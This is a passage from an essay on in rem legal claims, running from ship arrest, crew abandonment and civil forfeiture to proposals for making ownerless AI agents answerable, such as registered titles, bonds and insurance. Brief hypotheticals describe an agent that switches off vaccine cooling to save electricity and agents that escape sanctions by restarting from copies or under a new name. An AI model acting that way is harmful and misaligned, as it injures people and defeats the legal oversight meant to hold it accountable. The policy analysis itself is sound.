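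The companies' own lawsuit against Hyundai has also stalled. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled on 3 August that it should be heard in another forum, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. The companies were appealing that decision in October, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

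### One ship, one company

The *Dali*'s victims were fortunate that the ship's owner and manager were established companies with good insurance and came to court. Many ships belong to a company that owns nothing else. A shipping group with twenty vessels may set up twenty such companies so that claims over a disaster on one ship cannot be enforced against the other nineteen. A claimant can win a judgment in personam against the owner and find that its only asset is the damaged ship.

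A ship flies a flag of convenience when it is registered in a country with which its real owners have little connection. This can make the people behind the company harder to find. Panama and Liberia run two of the largest registers of this kind, known as open registers. Many ships on them are well run, but an owner can combine an open register with a shell company and hired directors, leaving a claimant with only a name on a certificate and perhaps an address at a law firm.

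Many countries allow sister-ship arrest, in which a claimant arrests another ship with the same owner. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, all that remained of the ship was a lifeboat worth $50. The British government waited for the *Lake Palourde*, a tanker with the same owner, and arrested it when it stopped in Singapore in July 1967. The owner had to provide security to get it back, and Britain and France eventually shared a settlement of £3 million.

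One-ship companies defeat this remedy because they give ships in the same fleet different legal owners. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the English Court of Appeal refused to treat two such ships as sisters merely because their owners were linked. South African courts, by contrast, can arrest an "associated ship" if the same person controls both owning companies. Elsewhere, a claimant usually has to persuade a court to disregard the separation between companies, which requires evidence about who really ran them. Splitting AI activity among thinly funded entities would create the same difficulty.

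The more durable response to the *Torrey Canyon* was compulsory insurance. Under a 1969 treaty, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have cover for pollution damage, and victims can sue the insurer directly. Later treaties did the same for spills of ships' own fuel and for wreck removal. Victims don't need to find the owner or rely on the ship being worth enough to cover the loss. Port officials can ask for the insurance certificate before an accident, but investigators have found forged certificates on tankers that carry sanctioned oil.

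Compulsory cover has limits too. Many shipping nations, though not the United States, follow an international convention that caps general liability by a ship's tonnage. On its current scale, the cap for a ship of the *Dali*'s size would be roughly $175 million at 2024 exchange rates. That is four times the American figure and does not shrink when the ship is wrecked, but claimants can recover more only by proving that the owner personally intended the loss or was knowingly reckless. Maryland may well have been better off under the older American rule, whose cap was much lower but easier to overcome.

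### Crews left aboard

The *Dali* was valuable but caused a much larger loss. Even an abandoned crew's small claims can exceed the value of the ship, which may be worth almost nothing. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), an owner abandons a sailor by failing to pay for the journey home, by leaving the sailor without food and other necessities, or by otherwise cutting ties, which includes failing to pay wages for at least two months.

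The ILO and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, keep a joint database of abandonment cases. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that reports many of them, counted 132 abandoned ships in 2023, 312 in 2024 and 410 in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. The 2025 cases involved 6,223 sailors, and around four in five of the ships flew what the ITF classes as flags of convenience. The ITF put the unpaid wages at $25.8 million, or about $4,100 per sailor, and said it had recovered $16.5 million.

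Sailors can go unpaid even though their wages rank near the top when a court sells a ship, because the costs of keeping and selling the ship come out of the price first. Suppose an old cargo ship with fifteen crew and a payroll of $30,000 a month would fetch $500,000 as scrap. The crew have gone ten months without pay and a court sale takes another four, so by the sale they are owed $420,000. The berth, food, generator fuel, guards and court fees cost $250,000. That leaves $250,000 for the crew, or about 60 cents on the dollar, and nothing for the fuel supplier or the bank.

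Somebody also has to start the process, and a sailor who has not been paid for months can rarely hire a lawyer in a foreign port or advance the cost of keeping the ship. Other creditors will not pay for a sale that would benefit only the crew. The port may insist that enough sailors stay aboard to keep the ship safe, and the sailors may fear that they will never be paid if they go home. Each month of delay adds to the wages they are owed and lowers the value of the ship.

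In 2017, Egyptian officials detained the cargo ship *Aman* near Suez because its safety certificates had expired, and its owners ran short of money. The captain was ashore, so a court named the chief officer, Mohammed Aisha, as the ship's legal guardian. He could not leave Egypt while he held that role, and he spent nearly four years on the ship, the last part of that time alone. In April 2021 a union representative agreed to take his place. Despite the title of guardian, Aisha was a custodian who answered to the court for the ship's safety, and nobody expected him to represent its interests.

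Since January 2017, the Maritime Labour Convention has required shipowners to carry insurance or other financial security in case they abandon a crew. This cover pays for the journey home, essentials such as food, water and medical care until the sailors get home, and up to four months of unpaid wages. Sailors can claim directly from the provider, which can then try to recover the money from the owner. The provider must also give the flag state at least 30 days' notice before cancelling the cover.

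On the imaginary cargo ship, the crew could call on the insurer after two months, collect their back pay and fly home without waiting for a buyer. If they stayed for ten months, the policy would still cover only four months' wages, or $120,000 of the $300,000 owed, and they would have to pursue the ship or its owner for the rest. Abandonment cases have kept rising since 2017, partly because the security pays for the consequences but gives a failing owner little reason to keep the crew on. It also doesn't help sailors whose ship has no valid cover and whose flag state doesn't respond.

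A ship's value is a good fund for paying claims when the claim is modest and the ship is still worth running, as with an unpaid fuel bill or an ordinary collision. In Baltimore the bridge cost more than 100 times the fund, and on an abandoned ship the fund can disappear while the debt grows. In both cases victims have depended on money from outside the ship, most reliably from an insurer that had agreed in advance to pay. An AI agent's wallet would be an even weaker fund, because its balance may have no relation to the harm the agent can do and the agent could spend it in seconds.

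## State seizure of cars, bitcoin and ownerless software

Governments also bring claims against things, usually to punish or prevent crime rather than to compensate anyone. They do this through civil forfeiture, an action in rem in which the state asks a court for permanent ownership of property linked to an offence. The state doesn't have to convict anybody first, a rule that goes back in American law to *The Palmyra*. Defendants have included houses, cash, cars and, more recently, cryptocurrency of the kind an AI agent might hold.

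### The deodand

For several centuries, an object or animal that killed someone in England was forfeit to the Crown as a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury decided which object or animal had caused the death and what it was worth. The Crown was supposed to sell it and spend the money on a pious purpose, but usually the owner paid a fine equal to its value instead. If the owner couldn't pay, the local township had to. Forfeiture could depend on the victim's age. A stationary cart was a deodand if an adult fell from it and died, but not if a small child did.

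Alexander and colleagues mention a medieval belief that harmful objects contained evil spirits. But the authorities seem to have cared more about the money, since an owner who paid a fine could keep a cart that had caused harm. Under an older custom, the owner gave the object itself to the victim's side, whereas the deodand went to the Crown and left the victim's family with nothing.

Deodands had become rare or nominal by the early nineteenth century, when juries revived them in response to railway deaths. English law then gave relatives no damages for a death, so juries used deodands to punish railway companies. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train ran into a landslip at Sonning Cutting in Berkshire, killing eight passengers. The jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the train. A government inspector cleared the company of blame, and a court later quashed the award on technical grounds.

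In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand, the Crown's claim against a thing that had caused a death. In its place, the Fatal Accidents Act of the same year let relatives sue whoever had wrongfully caused the death and receive the damages. This was a clear improvement for victims' families, provided they could find someone to sue.

### Tina Bennis's half of a car

In October 1988, Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a parked Pontiac. He and his wife, Tina, jointly owned the car, which they had bought for $600 weeks earlier. After a court convicted him of gross indecency, the state sued to take the car as a public nuisance. Tina Bennis had known nothing about the offence and asked for her half of the car's value. The trial judge gave her nothing, noting that the couple had another car and that hardly any money would be left after costs.

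The US Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on a long line of decisions, starting with *The Palmyra*, in which owners had lost property because of how someone else used it. He concluded that the Constitution did not require a state to spare an innocent owner.

Justice Kennedy's dissent is more useful for thinking about AI. He explained the old ship cases as a matter of necessity, because the owners might be half a world away and the ship was often the only thing a court could reach. A court could easily reach the owner of a car in Detroit who had a known address. On Kennedy's reasoning, the case for taking an AI agent's assets without asking who was at fault is strongest when the agent has no reachable owner, and much weaker when a company is plainly running it.

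Congress changed the federal rule in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. An owner can now keep property, but must prove that they did not know about the illegal use, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. Someone who acquired the property after the offence must normally show that they paid for it and had no reason to suspect anything. This is more lenient than maritime law, under which an innocent buyer can lose a ship to an old lien. The Act doesn't govern forfeitures under state law.

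*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned how long owners wait for a hearing after police seize their cars. Police in Alabama seized Halima Culley's car after they stopped her son in it and found marijuana. They seized Lena Sutton's car after she lent it to a friend, whom they arrested with methamphetamine. Alabama filed forfeiture cases within two weeks of each seizure. Both women eventually won as innocent owners, but Sutton waited more than a year and Culley about 20 months. They argued that they should have had an early hearing at which the state had to justify keeping the cars.

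The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. Justice Sotomayor stressed in dissent that police departments often profit from what they seize and that owners with little money may give up while they wait. A shipowner whose vessel a private creditor has arrested can demand a prompt hearing under Rule E of the federal admiralty rules, but a parent who needs a seized car to get to work has no equivalent constitutional right.

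### Who contests a seizure, and who keeps the money

Most federal forfeitures never reach a judge. If the government sends notice and nobody files a valid claim in time, the agency that seized the property can usually declare it forfeited. This is called administrative forfeiture, and the share of cases that end this way is a rough measure of how often owners don't contest the seizure.

The best-known figures come from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents owners and campaigns to end civil forfeiture. In the 2015 edition of its report *Policing for Profit*, it calculated that 88% of the Justice Department's civil forfeitures between 1997 and 2013 were administrative. The department's own inspector general found a similar pattern in 2017. Over roughly a decade, the Drug Enforcement Administration had taken about $3.2 billion in cash through administrative forfeiture,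 around four-fifths of all the cash it had seized.

These numbers don't show how many of the silent owners were innocent. A drug courier has good reasons not to explain a bag of money in court, but an innocent person with a small loss may stay away too. The 2020 edition of *Policing for Profit* put the median cash forfeiture at $1,276 across the 21 states with usable data, and the cost of a lawyer for even a simple case at $3,000 or more. Hiring a lawyer would therefore usually cost more than the owner could recover. The inspector general also examined 100 cash seizures that agents had made without a warrant and without finding drugs. The agency could connect only 44 of them to any investigation, arrest or prosecution.

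According to the same edition, law enforcement can keep all the proceeds in 32 states and at the federal level. The firm's bias matters less here because anyone can check the statutes. Victims of the underlying crime can ask the Justice Department for a share of federal forfeitures, but whether they are paid is largely up to the department. An arrested ship's creditors don't depend on such discretion, because the law sets the order in which they are paid.

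### 127,271 bitcoin as defendants

On 14 October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a case whose only defendants were "approximately 127,271 bitcoin" and anything traceable to them. It was the largest forfeiture in American history, at about $15 billion. The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) alleges that the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Chen allegedly ran compounds where trafficked workers, under threat of violence, befriended strangers online and talked them into fake investments. Chen denies the charges.

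Prosecutors must connect the coins to a crime, and the link is indirect. The FBI traced the coins in Chen's wallets mainly to bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by verifying transactions, and to accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The government alleges that stolen money paid for the mining. According to the complaint, Chen boasted that the mining business was very profitable "because there is no cost". The government also argues that Chen mixed stolen funds with newly mined coins to hide their origin, which would make the coins forfeitable as property involved in money laundering.

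American prosecutors have brought forfeiture cases against cryptocurrency for years, even though the defendants are only entries on a digital ledger. Getting hold of the coins is harder, because only someone with a bitcoin address's private key, a kind of password, can move them. Chen used "unhosted" wallets, meaning no exchange or other company kept the keys for him. According to the complaint, he personally kept records of the seed phrases, lists of words from which anyone can rebuild the keys.

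A marshal can fix a warrant to a ship and ask customs officers to refuse it clearance, but a court order freezing 127,271 bitcoin has no effect unless someone with the keys obeys it. If Chen had kept his coins at a cooperative exchange, prosecutors could have served the order there. One exchange mentioned in the complaint, based in China, doesn't respond to American legal process, and the US Department of Justice gives this as a reason criminals like it. To seize coins in an unhosted wallet, the government has to get the keys.

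It evidently did, because the complaint states that the coins were already at addresses under American control. How they got there is still unclear. According to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), someone took the coins from LuBian, a mining operation that prosecutors link to Chen, in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. The coins stayed put until June 2024, when they moved to new wallets. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of leading the original hack. Others suspect an insider, or a friendly hacker who gave the coins to the government.

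The government had the coins before it asked a judge for title, whereas in a ship arrest the claimant goes to court first and the marshal seizes the ship afterwards. Control of the coins also doesn't confer ownership. A thief who copies a private key can move the coins without becoming their owner, and the government still has to win its case to keep them.

Dozens of parties now claim the coins. They include people with unpaid American judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism, who say that LuBian mined the bitcoin in Iran with the regime's backing. Prosecutors reply that the link to Iran is extremely tenuous. Chen, whom Cambodia extradited to China in January 2026, is also a claimant. On 10 March his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case and to make the government explain how it got the bitcoin. Prosecutors answered that he has no standing. The dispute was still before Judge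 Rachel Kovner later that month, when Bloomberg Government put the coins' value at roughly $9 billion. Their value had fallen by about $6 billion while the parties argued over them.

People also disagree about where the money should go. In March 2025 President Trump created a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve to hold bitcoin forfeited to the government. L33tz, in *US Wants To Keep 127,000 BTC In Largest Forfeiture in History*, argues that the reserve gives officials a perverse incentive to keep coins rather than return them to fraud victims. The executive order allows repayment of identifiable victims, but the reserve gives the government a new use for whatever victims fail to claim. This raises a concern similar to the one about police departments and seized cars.

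A newer case has a more obvious victim, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency from it in October 2026, and in November prosecutors moved to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of the stolen funds. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes this as part of an effort to help Binance recover over $6 billion. Forfeiture can therefore serve victims quite well if the government wants it to.

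A private lawsuit in New York shows that a judgment over bitcoin may be worth little without the wallets' private keys. In March 2026 a plaintiff using the name Noah Doe, together with two companies, sued 39,069 unknown "John Does" in state court for ownership of 39,069 inactive bitcoin wallets. The wallets hold some 3.8 million coins, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' theory that a long-dormant wallet is lost or abandoned property under ordinary state law.

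A judge paused the case and set a hearing for 14 July, according to Coin Insider's *New York Judge Stays Lawsuit Over 39,069 Dormant Bitcoin Wallets*. About 21,900 of the addresses may belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor. The attorney Ian R. Cohen argues that New York's lost-property law covers only physical objects, and that dormant bitcoin on a public ledger isn't abandoned anyway. The second point seems right as common sense, since people bury gold for decades without giving it up. Even if the plaintiffs won, the judgment would not transfer any coins. They would have a claim against anyone who later appeared with a key, and perhaps against an exchange that received the coins. Similarly, a court could be willing to award the money in an ownerless AI agent's wallet even though nobody could collect it.

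### Tornado Cash and the right to exclude

Bitcoin can be hard to seize, but someone can own it. Tornado Cash raised the question of whether software can have no owner. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Its developers put them on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019.

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides where money came from. Suppose Ann sends 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, from her wallet to one of its pools and gets a secret password in return. A week later she uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet with no visible connection to her. If she is the only customer that week, anyone can guess that the two wallets are linked. If thousands of people are depositing and withdrawing the same amount, it is very difficult to tell which wallets are linked.

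Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction. If Ann covers it by first sending ether to the new wallet, she recreates the link she wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee for her and deducting it, plus a charge, from the withdrawal.

At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed this power over at least twenty of the contracts. Since then nobody has been able to edit those contracts, switch them off or stop a particular person from using them.

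Many Tornado Cash users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, for example, used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, including 37 smart contracts. Three months later it replaced that listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. Unlike forfeiture, sanctions freeze property without making the government its owner, but the law behind them still requires some property to freeze.

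Almeida and five other users sued, lost in a federal trial court in Texas, and won on appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) noted that the statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign national has an interest. He reasoned that property covers only what someone can own, and that owning a thing normally includes being able to exclude others from it. Because nobody can exclude anyone from the pools, he concluded that they aren't property and that OFAC had no power to block them.

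The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything else on the regulations' list, from bank deposits to ships, is something a person can own, so these phrases must mean ownable things too. He also held that the pools are neither contracts nor services. The Treasury also compared the pools to a patent, which earns money for its holder, but the pools themselves paid nobody. Some people could earn fees from Tornado Cash by locking up its TORN tokens to vote on its affairs. Those fees came from a separate registry of relayers, which people could still alter, and users didn't have to use a relayer.

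The court's practical argument is more persuasive than its argument from dictionary definitions. The North Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions, because the pools kept running. The sanctions could only deter people and companies that were willing to obey them. Circle, which issues a digital coin pegged to the dollar, obeyed and froze about $75,000 of its coins at the listed addresses. It had kept the power to freeze any coin it issues. An AI agent's savings are therefore much easier to freeze if it holds them in such coins than if it holds them in ether.

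*Van Loon* is also a narrow ruling. The court interpreted one statute, which Congress can amend, and it didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could sanction. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many online organisations keep some control over their software, so the reasoning would probably not protect them. The ruling doesn't imply that the ether in the pools was ownerless, since only someone who held the password for a deposit could withdraw it.

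The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist in March 2025, and the next month the Texas court permanently barred it from enforcing the old listing. In May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. A third developer, Roman Semenov, remained personally under sanctions. When the state couldn't seize the software, it pursued the developers, which works only while they are alive and within reach.

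### Ooki DAO, which never came to court

Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run shared software. The software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company bZeroX built the software and handed control to the group in 2021, after a founder told members that the change would help protect the project from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and, on the same day, sued the DAO for offering illegal trading.

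The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups told the court that this was insufficient, and that a DAO was a technology and so could not be sued. Judge William Orrick made the CFTC also serve the two founders, because they held tokens. He then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law, like a club that has never registered as a company, and that the CFTC could sue it.

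Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. Because the claim was in personam, the judgment gave the CFTC no particular asset. A regulator with a default judgment against an online group still has to find the group's money or pursue its members, whereas a court can auction an arrested ship if nobody answers the claim. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to treating people as members, and so as potentially liable, merely because they had voted with their tokens.

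Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, Ooki's software had people in charge, because token holders could vote to change it. Most AI agents today also have someone in charge, since whoever runs the server can switch the agent off. A court can order that person to stop the agent or hand over its wallet keys, though it can't recover every copy of the model's weights. If the agent has no owner, nobody will file a claim to its wallet, and a government that controls the keys will win by default. Under present forfeiture law, the money would belong to the state, and the person the agent had harmed would have to apply for a share.

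## Proposals to seize an AI agent or its assets

Forfeiture would send an ownerless agent's money to the state. Two proposals would instead let the people it harmed claim against the agent directly, much as the owner of a wrecked pier can claim against the ship that hit it. *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent "Robot Lawyers"* (Loy, 2022) proposes this for software that practises law, and Leibo and colleagues propose it for long-running AI agents in general.

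### Loy's robot lawyers

Loy's main example is DoNotPay, an app that began by contesting parking tickets and later offered to help users sue anyone in a small claims court. No human lawyer checked its work. If such a program gives a client bad advice, Loy argues, the client may have nobody to sue. The company may be unable to form a lawyer-client relationship, so malpractice law may not apply to it. Strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, and legal advice isn't one. A negligence claim may also fail if it was reasonable to trust the software, and Loy cites a vendor's study in which a program found 94% of the risky terms in a contract, compared with 85% for human lawyers. The law of agency makes a company answer for its agents only if they are legal persons, and software is not.

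This reading is rather pessimistic, since a company that sells legal software chooses what to sell and what to promise. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, later accused DoNotPay of overstating what its software could do, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

Loy would let the client sue the software in rem. He builds on an article by Dana Koerner, who relies on *The China* to argue that a patient injured by a medical robot could have a lien on the robot even if no human was at fault. A hospital robot has resale value, but Loy concedes that a program has no inherent value for a lien to attach to, and suggests a lien on the program's profits or revenues instead.

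That concession weakens the comparison with ships. A program's revenue normally goes into a company's bank account, so a court that can intercept the money has usually found a company to sue. The revenue may also dry up if customers leave after hearing about the malpractice, whereas a ship still has scrap value if nobody wants to sail it.

Loy finds a better precedent in the federal law on cybersquatting, which is registering internet addresses to profit from someone else's trademark. If a trademark owner can't find the person who registered an address, the law allows a claim in rem against the address itself. Although an address is only a database entry, a federal court held that Congress can "make data property and assign its place of registration as its situs", meaning its legal location. The court can order the registry to transfer or cancel the address, and the previous holder can't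 keep using a copy because everyone's computers look up addresses in the same registry. But the law doesn't allow damages in such a claim, so Loy's proposal would need a broader statute.

Loy also suggests letting clients sue registered robot lawyers in personam, and requiring malpractice insurance because the software may own nothing. Oregon's bar already requires human lawyers to buy malpractice coverage from its own fund. Insurance would provide most of the compensation, since a client who can claim on a policy has little reason to arrest a program.

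### A registered title to operate

Leibo and colleagues would let courts seize an AI agent's operating capital, "arrest" its core software, or revoke its registered title to operate. An alternative to suing software is to require every agent to have an owner or guardian who answers for it, but they argue that an owner may escape liability by claiming not to have controlled or foreseen the agent's decision. They add that the rule fails completely if the owner dies or hides.

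The title would be a certificate that an agent needs to do business legally. Companies that provide large AI models would check the title before serving an agent and turn away any agent on a sanctions list. A victim would bring a claim against the title, and a court that upheld the claim could take the title away.

Leibo and colleagues outline two ways to run the register. In the individualist scheme, each agent has its own permanent identity. A registrar verifies the operator, if there is one, checks a digital fingerprint of the agent's code, and may hold a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules. After an accident, sanctions apply only to that agent, and similar agents continue to operate as before.

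In the relational scheme, the registrar asks who created the agent, who has agreed to supervise it, and which organisation it works in. An agent with no supervisor can't register. If a registered agent causes harm, it receives the heaviest penalty, but its supervisor may also lose some capacity, the other agents in its organisation may go on probation, and later agents from the same creator may face closer checks.

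The relational scheme works better against an agent that tries to start again under a new name, because the replacement would need a creator, a supervisor and an organisation willing to accept the risk. However, customers of well-behaved agents may lose service because of a fault elsewhere in the group, and the victim receives nothing extra unless the other members have put up money.

Leibo and colleagues compare an agent without a title to a medieval outlaw, whom anyone could punish without breaking the law. They suggest that a system could even encourage others to seize a sanctioned agent's assets. This would be a poor way to compensate anyone because, unlike a court sale, it would reward whoever moved fastest and give thieves a reason to get agents sanctioned.

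### What a court could take

Suppose an AI agent controls the cooling for 300 small cold stores. It runs an open-weight model on rented servers and keeps $40,000 in a crypto wallet. The person who set it up died last year, and nobody can trace any heirs. One night, to save electricity, it switches off the cooling in a warehouse and ruins $2 million of a drug company's vaccines.

| What the court takes | Can the court keep others from using it? | What would it fetch? | Who loses service? |
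|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, because other copies exist | Nothing for an open-weight model | Nobody, while copies remain |
| Hardware | Yes | The price of used servers, which belong to the hosting company | The 300 stores and the host's other customers |
| Bank account | Yes, if the bank obeys | The balance | The stores, once the agent can't pay for its servers |
| Crypto wallet | Only with the keys, or if the coin's issuer can freeze it | $40,000 at most | The stores, for the same reason |
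| Credentials | Usually, because the issuer can cancel them | Nothing | The stores, at once |
| Registration | Yes, if everyone checks one register | Nothing, if the title is non-transferable | The stores, and perhaps users of related agents |

Arrest pushes a shipowner to offer security because the owner has no copy of the ship to trade with. If a marshal took a disk holding an AI agent's weights, the agent could keep running from another copy. Auctioning the disk would raise nothing, because the buyer would get a file that other people already had. A court could order everyone who holds a copy to stop using it, but that order would be against people rather than the agent, and would work only on those the court could find.

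A competitor might pay billions of dollars for the secret weights of a leading company's unreleased model, but such a model has an owner, who would post security long before any auction. A judge might also hesitate to sell a powerful model to the highest bidder.

Servers look more like ships, since they have a location and nobody can copy them, but the cold-store agent only rents its servers. The court in *The China* held a ship liable for a pilot's mistake even though the owner was innocent. That pilot was steering the whole ship, whereas one machine in a data centre may serve many unrelated customers. Seizing it would punish them and the hosting company, and the agent could restart elsewhere from a backup.

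An agent's memory and instructions are files, so anyone who copies the agent can copy them as well. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which carries on an old company's business without its debts. But the copy can't duplicate a bank balance or keep using a login that the issuer has cancelled. The parts of an agent that a court can hold are mostly those controlled by another organisation, such as a bank, a coin issuer or a registry. The court would also have to act without warning, as courts do when they arrest a ship.

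Cancelling the agent's credentials would stop it fastest, but could leave the cooling at 299 other stores unmanaged and ruin more vaccines. A court that took over the agent would need a custodian to run it or move its customers elsewhere, and the custodian's bill might use up much of the $40,000.

Like an internet address, registration avoids the copying problem because a copied certificate is useless once the register marks it as revoked. But Leibo and colleagues favour non-transferable identities, to prevent a trade in clean records, so a court couldn't sell a seized title to pay the drug company. Revoking the title could keep the agent out of lawful business, but the victim would have to seek money elsewhere.

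### Reaching a model through its owner

American regulators have already made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, settled allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and trained face-recognition software on their photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed even partly from users' biometric data, and to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. The company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

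WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. The FTC settlement required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) reports that the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 to stop using face recognition after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order, which the FTC filed in federal court, also required Rite Aid to delete models. According to the privacy group EPIC, the principle is to stop a business from profiting further from models built on illegally obtained data.

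Such a settlement can affect even a company that nobody has accused. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai then certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them.

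In these cases officials relied on a company to delete every copy of a model, so they didn't have to find and seize the copies themselves. The company's managers could go to prison for lying. Everalbum also had to keep records for ten years and let the FTC interview its staff. This solves part of the copying problem, because an owner usually knows where its copies are and has a strong reason not to keep one secretly. If an agent has no owner, nobody can promise that every copy has been deleted. Deletion also doesn't compensate anyone, because it destroys the asset, whereas a court can sell a ship to raise money.

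### A $40,000 wallet and a $2 million loss

Suppose the drug company has only a claim in rem, a court seizes the wallet, and the court's costs are $15,000. The company would then receive $25,000, or 1.25 cents for each dollar it lost. It might decide not to sue, since it would also have to pay a lawyer.

Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a peculium was a fund that an owner let a slave use to run a business, and the owner's liability for the business's debts was limited to the value of the fund. The digital version would be registered capital or insurance that covers harm the agent may cause. The capital would sit in something like an escrow account so the agent couldn't spend it.

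If the drug company could claim a $500,000 bond as well as the wallet, it would recover $525,000 after the same court costs, or about 26 cents on the dollar. An insurance policy with a $2 million limit would cover the whole loss. Insurers who expected such an accident once in 200 years would have to charge at least $10,000 a year to break even, before their own expenses. That is a quarter of everything the agent owns. Some agents couldn't afford it, and arguably those agents shouldn't be running cold stores. An insurer would also have its own reasons to demand safeguards that an owner might otherwise have required, such as an alarm that wakes a human when a warehouse warms up.

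The Roman precedent has a drawback when an agent does have an owner, because the peculium capped what the owner had to pay. If the cold-store agent belonged to a company worth $50 million, a cap of $500,000 would cost the victim $1.5 million it could otherwise claim. Victims gain from a compulsory fund only if it sets a minimum and leaves other claims open.

The peculium covered business debts, not harm of this kind. When a slave damaged someone's property, the owner had to pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim, and this duty passed to anyone who later bought the slave. This rule, known as noxal liability, resembles the maritime lien more closely than the peculium does. Chesterman also favours financial security for AI systems, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight, but would impose these requirements on humans and companies without making the AI system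 a person.

### Twenty companies and one model

Operators of AI agents could imitate the one-ship company far more cheaply than shipowners can set one up. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) credits law professor Shawn Bayern with showing that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. If that works, an agent could get its own company without a special AI statute.

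Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank sees two separate problems with requiring each AI entity to hold some capital, according to Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Owners can divide their activity among many thinly funded entities at almost no cost, and a single defect can cause harm across every entity that uses the same model. The table compares a business run as one firm, with $1 million and twenty agents, to the same business split into twenty companies.

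| Event | Paid by one company with $1 million | Paid by twenty companies with $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent causes an $800,000 loss | $800,000 | $50,000 |
| A shared defect makes all twenty agents cause $800,000 losses | $1 million of $16 million | $1 million of $16 million |

Splitting the firm saves its owner $750,000 in the first row, all of it at the victim's expense. A rule that tied capital to the size of each company's business wouldn't prevent this, since the twenty small companies would need the same total capital as the large one. A flat minimum for each company would make splitting more expensive, but Zucca finds that owners could put a few units in each company and still keep most of the protection.

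Zucca would address splitting by adding up liability across entities under common control. That would restore the $800,000 payment but would not help the victims in the second row. Insurance usually works because only a few policyholders have accidents in the same year, but agents that all run on the same faulty model can all fail on the same day.

The company that trained the model is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but according to Zucca, it bears only a small part of the harm under current rules. Zucca compares it to a bank that makes loans, packages them as securities and sells them. Such a bank may lend carelessly because investors take the losses, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. Victims of an AI defect are in a worse position than those investors because they can't put a price on the risk they carry. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all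 of the loss that the operators can't pay, which in the table is $15 million. If nobody can observe how much work the developer put into safety, it should bear the full $16 million.

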